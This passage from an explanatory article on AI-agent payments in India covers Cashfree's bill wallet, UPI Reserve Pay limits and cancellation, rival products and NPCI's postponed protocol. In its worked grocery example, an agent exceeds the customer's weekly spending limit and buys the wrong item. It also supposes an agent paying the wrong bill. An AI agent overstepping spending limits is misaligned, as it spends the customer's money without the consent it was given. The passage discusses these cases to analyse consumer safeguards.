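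The wallet is an invite-only beta for bills such as electricity, gas, broadband and mobile service, so an agent can't yet use it for the ₹900 grocery order. Cashfree co-founder Reeju Datta told Business Standard that the company was testing payments for travel, food, groceries and e-commerce.

Bills are a sensible place to start because the customer already knows the company and has no brand or size to choose, but an agent can still pay the wrong one. Makhana Mornings gives the example of a customer who lets an agent pay one electricity bill of up to ₹2,000 by Friday. A ₹1,850 bill for somebody else's meter would meet all three conditions. A list of customer-approved account numbers would prevent this, but neither outlet reports that the wallet has one.

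Neither outlet explains how the wallet meets RBI's two-factor rule when the customer isn't there to approve a payment. RBI exempts repeat payments under a mandate from the rule, which could suit a monthly bill better than an occasional grocery order. This may be another reason Cashfree began with bills.

Cashfree said that more than 100 personal agents and bot builders had integrated the wallet at launch, but not how many customers have put money in. Business Standard also reports that traffic from AI agents on Cashfree's checkout has grown 16-fold since the financial year began in April. Without a starting number, the amount of traffic is unclear, and not every visit leads to a payment. Most of that period came before the WebMCP launch, so WebMCP can explain little of the growth, and Cashfree presumably has a way to recognise agents that doesn't depend on tool calls.

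### How UPI Reserve Pay works

Reserve Pay is the main way to approve UPI purchases in advance. RBI announced the underlying function in December 2022, long before Indian payment companies began selling products for agents. Inc42's *UPI To Soon Have Single-Block-And-Multiple Debits Functionality* reports that the central bank intended it for online shopping and investment in securities.

A reserve at a grocery shop works as follows:

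1. The customer chooses an amount and an end date, and approves the reserve in a UPI app with their PIN.
2. The bank blocks that amount. The money stays in the account and can earn interest, but the customer can't spend it elsewhere.
3. When the customer or their agent places an order, the shop requests a debit through its payment company. The bank pays from the reserve without asking for the PIN again.
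4. The customer receives a notification of the debit.
5. When the reserve expires, the bank releases whatever is left. The shop can also release it earlier.

Customers can also reserve part of a credit line on UPI or part of the limit on a credit card on RuPay, India's domestic card network. The agent doesn't need access to any of these accounts because the shop collects the money.

Cashfree's developer documentation limits a reserve to ₹10,000 and 90 days, although the limit can be higher for share trading. Razorpay lists the same two limits. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) cites NPCI figures of 24.51 billion UPI transactions worth ₹29.82 trillion in August. That is an average of about ₹1,200, so a full reserve would cover roughly eight average payments.

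Each reserve is for one merchant. An agent that compares prices at three grocery shops would need a reserve at each, which could block up to ₹30,000 of the customer's money. Otherwise, it would have to ask for a PIN whenever it chose a new shop. If Cashfree opens the wallet to groceries, it should suit this kind of shopping better, since the agent could pay any seller on the company's network from one balance.

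The merchant also has to be in a permitted category. *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from Pine Labs, another Indian payments company, lists nine category codes, including those for grocers, department stores, fast food, pharmacies, taxis and online marketplaces. Pine Labs says that NPCI will add more.

The customer's app and bank must also support Reserve Pay. Cashfree lists only three UPI apps, Paytm, Navi and BHIM, and not PhonePe or Google Pay, which handle most UPI payments. For savings accounts, it lists eight banks, including State Bank of India, ICICI and Axis. Cashfree expects to add more apps, but for now many customers can't reserve money this way.

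### Can the customer cancel a reserve?

NPCI's *Brand Guideline* tells merchants that their apps must let customers change or cancel a reserve, with the option clearly marked in the user's profile. It also shows how customers can remove a reserve in the UPI app. Cashfree tells merchants that customers can cancel from the UPI app.

Pine Labs, by contrast, tells merchants in its FAQ that customers won't find a cancel option in the UPI app and have to ask the merchant to release the money. NPCI runs UPI, so its guideline is the better evidence of what apps should offer, but a particular app may not follow it yet. Cashfree also leaves open whether customers can revoke reserves in every merchant category.

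A customer should find the cancel button before letting an agent spend from a reserve. If the customer can cancel only by asking the shop, the agent may be able to place another order before the shop answers. Disconnecting the agent from the shop would stop it sooner.

Cancelling a reserve may not free the money at once. PayU's *UPI Reserve Pay* describes instant release after a cancellation, but also says that the customers' banks release the funds. It adds that PayU has built its own function to end expired reserves and so reduce the amount of money on hold, which suggests that banks don't always release it promptly.

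### A month of groceries on one approval

Seth imagines a customer who tells an agent to keep weekly grocery spending below ₹2,000. Suppose this customer also reserves ₹8,000 at one shop for four weeks.

| Week | Order | Left in the reserve | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | ₹8,000 | The customer enters the PIN |
| 1 | ₹1,850 | ₹6,150 | The agent places the usual order |
| 2 | ₹1,700 | ₹4,450 | The agent buys ₹300 of groundnut oil by mistake |
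| 3 | ₹2,600 | ₹1,850 | The agent stocks up because rice is on offer |
| 4 | ₹1,900 | ₹1,850 | The debit fails because the reserve is ₹50 short |

The customer probably wouldn't have noticed the mistake in week 2 even if asked for a PIN, because the UPI app shows only the payee and the amount. If the shop takes the oil back, the ₹300 returns to the customer's account but not to the reserve, which stays at ₹4,450.

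In week 3, the agent breaks the customer's rule and the payment still goes through, because the bank has no record of the weekly limit. The bank can check that the request comes from the right merchant, that the reserve hasn't expired and that enough money is left. If each payment needed a PIN, the customer would have seen ₹2,600 in the UPI app and could have refused. Instead, they find out from a notification after the shop has the money.

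They don't get a warning beforehand, either. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay* compares the feature with UPI Autopay, which people use for subscriptions. Autopay requires a notification 24 hours before each debit, but Reserve Pay doesn't. A day's notice would be impractical for a taxi ride, but it would give a grocery customer time to object.

In this example, the customer gives up the chance to refuse each order, and the only benefit is entering one PIN instead of four. The reserve is more useful if the agent orders milk every other day, or needs to order while the customer is at work and not looking at their phone.

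A smaller reserve would be safer. If the customer reserved ₹2,000 every Sunday and let it expire after a week, the bank would enforce the weekly limit. The agent could place any number of orders within that amount, and an error could cost at most ₹2,000. The customer would again have to enter a PIN four times a month, but could choose when.

### Razorpay, Pine Labs and PayU

Razorpay is Cashfree's closest competitor in this market. In October 2025, it started a pilot with OpenAI and NPCI that let customers buy through ChatGPT. The online grocer BigBasket and the telecoms company Vi (Vodafone Idea) were among the first sellers. Razorpay's Reserve Pay documentation includes demonstration videos for ChatGPT and Vodafone.

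Razorpay's approach is similar to Cashfree's Agentic Payments. Both companies can take money in a chat from a reserve the customer has already approved. The clearest difference is Cashfree's WebMCP checkout, which works with merchants that have done nothing to prepare for agents.

Pine Labs goes furthest in removing the customer from the payment. In June 2026, it launched P3P, a protocol that extends UPI's existing mandates to payments triggered by an AI agent. The customer authorises once, and the agent can then browse, select, negotiate and pay. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) quotes the company as saying the process involves "No human authentication."

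The interruption also gives the customer a chance to notice a mistake, so removing it suits some purchases much better than others. The first live service on P3P was Gullak, which sells digital gold and lets users have an agent buy it when the price reaches a target. Gold of a given purity is the same whoever buys it, and software can easily check the price. Groceries cost less but are much harder to specify.

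PayU also offers Reserve Pay, but promotes it mainly for pre-orders, reservations and delayed deliveries. A merchant can hold the money for 90 days, compared with seven on a card. This would help a shop that takes an agent's order today and delivers next month.

Public usage figures for these products are scarce. Razorpay's demonstrations and Gullak's launch show that agents can pay with a customer's advance approval, but not how many customers allow it. Even a few million such payments a month would be a tiny share of UPI, which handles nearly 800 million transactions a day.

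### Shared protocols for buying through a server

A shop that sells through its server could end up building a separate connection for every AI assistant. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to avoid this. It lets the agent pay with a credential that works only at one seller and up to a set amount.

Google backs two protocols. It introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify in January 2026. UCP does much the same job as the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and Shopify's tools use UCP's checkout statuses. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, covers how to prove that the customer approved a purchase. In the version Google first published, the customer signs a digital record of the exact cart. If they won't be present for the purchase, they sign their instructions beforehand, including any price limit.

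AP2 could help when an agent orders groundnut oil instead of sunflower oil, because a signed instruction to buy sunflower oil would show the mistake. The instruction wouldn't necessarily stop the order, but it would give the customer much better evidence in a dispute.

RBI's two-factor rule still applies to domestic payments that an agent arranges through any of these protocols.

### NPCI's postponed protocol

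NPCI has been developing its own UPI protocol that would let agents make small payments without the customer approving each one, according to *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. NPCI would also register and verify agents, so a shop or bank could know which agent it was dealing with and what the customer had allowed that agent to do. WebMCP doesn't provide either piece of information.

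The plan combines Reserve Pay with UPI Circle, which lets an account holder authorise someone else to pay from their account within set rules. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) explains that NPCI extended UPI Circle to software and connected devices on 8 October 2025. An agent could therefore have its own delegated access to an account, whereas Reserve Pay only lets a merchant draw on blocked money.

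*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that agents are likely to start with groceries and other frequent, cheap purchases. NPCI expects them to later respond to sales and carry out investment instructions. It may also change the limits on Reserve Pay for agents.

NPCI called off the protocol's planned 10 September launch in Mumbai the night before. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people who said the protocol was waiting for clearance from RBI. The concerns included user protection and who would be liable when an agent goes rogue. The sources expected NPCI to work on these for a few months and then seek approval again. NPCI didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

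Companies can already use Reserve Pay despite the postponement. But each company has to decide for itself how to identify agents and record what the customer allowed, so the same agent may follow different rules at different shops.

### Which purchases suit which route

The best way to pay depends on how serious a mistake would be, whether the customer is available, and how much the merchant has done to support agents.

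| Purchase | Most suitable way to pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gift from a small shop the customer has never used | Checkout for Agents | The shop needs no new code, and the customer can check the order before entering a PIN |
| Dinner, ordered while chatting with an assistant | A checkout inside the chat | The customer is already there to approve |
| Milk and bread several times a week | Reserve Pay with a small limit | The orders are cheap and come from one shop |
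| An electricity bill | Cashfree's wallet, for customers in the beta | The amount varies, but the customer knows the company and can set a maximum |
| Gold at a target price | P3P | The price may not last until the customer picks up the phone |
| A ₹60,000 laptop | Approval at the time of payment | The price is far above the Reserve Pay limit, and a mistake would be expensive |

Pharmacies are among the merchants that can use Reserve Pay, and people might delegate repeat prescriptions because they are small, regular orders. But a substitution that would be a nuisance with cooking oil could be dangerous with medicine. Customers who delegate these orders should either require the pharmacy to ask them directly about any substitute or check each order themselves before approving the payment.

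Checkout for Agents is a poor choice for payments that must go through while the customer is unavailable, because the order waits for a PIN and may expire. It is more useful for occasional purchases from the many shops that will never build an app for ChatGPT or a server for agents. For those shops, the realistic alternative is an agent that clicks through the same payment page.
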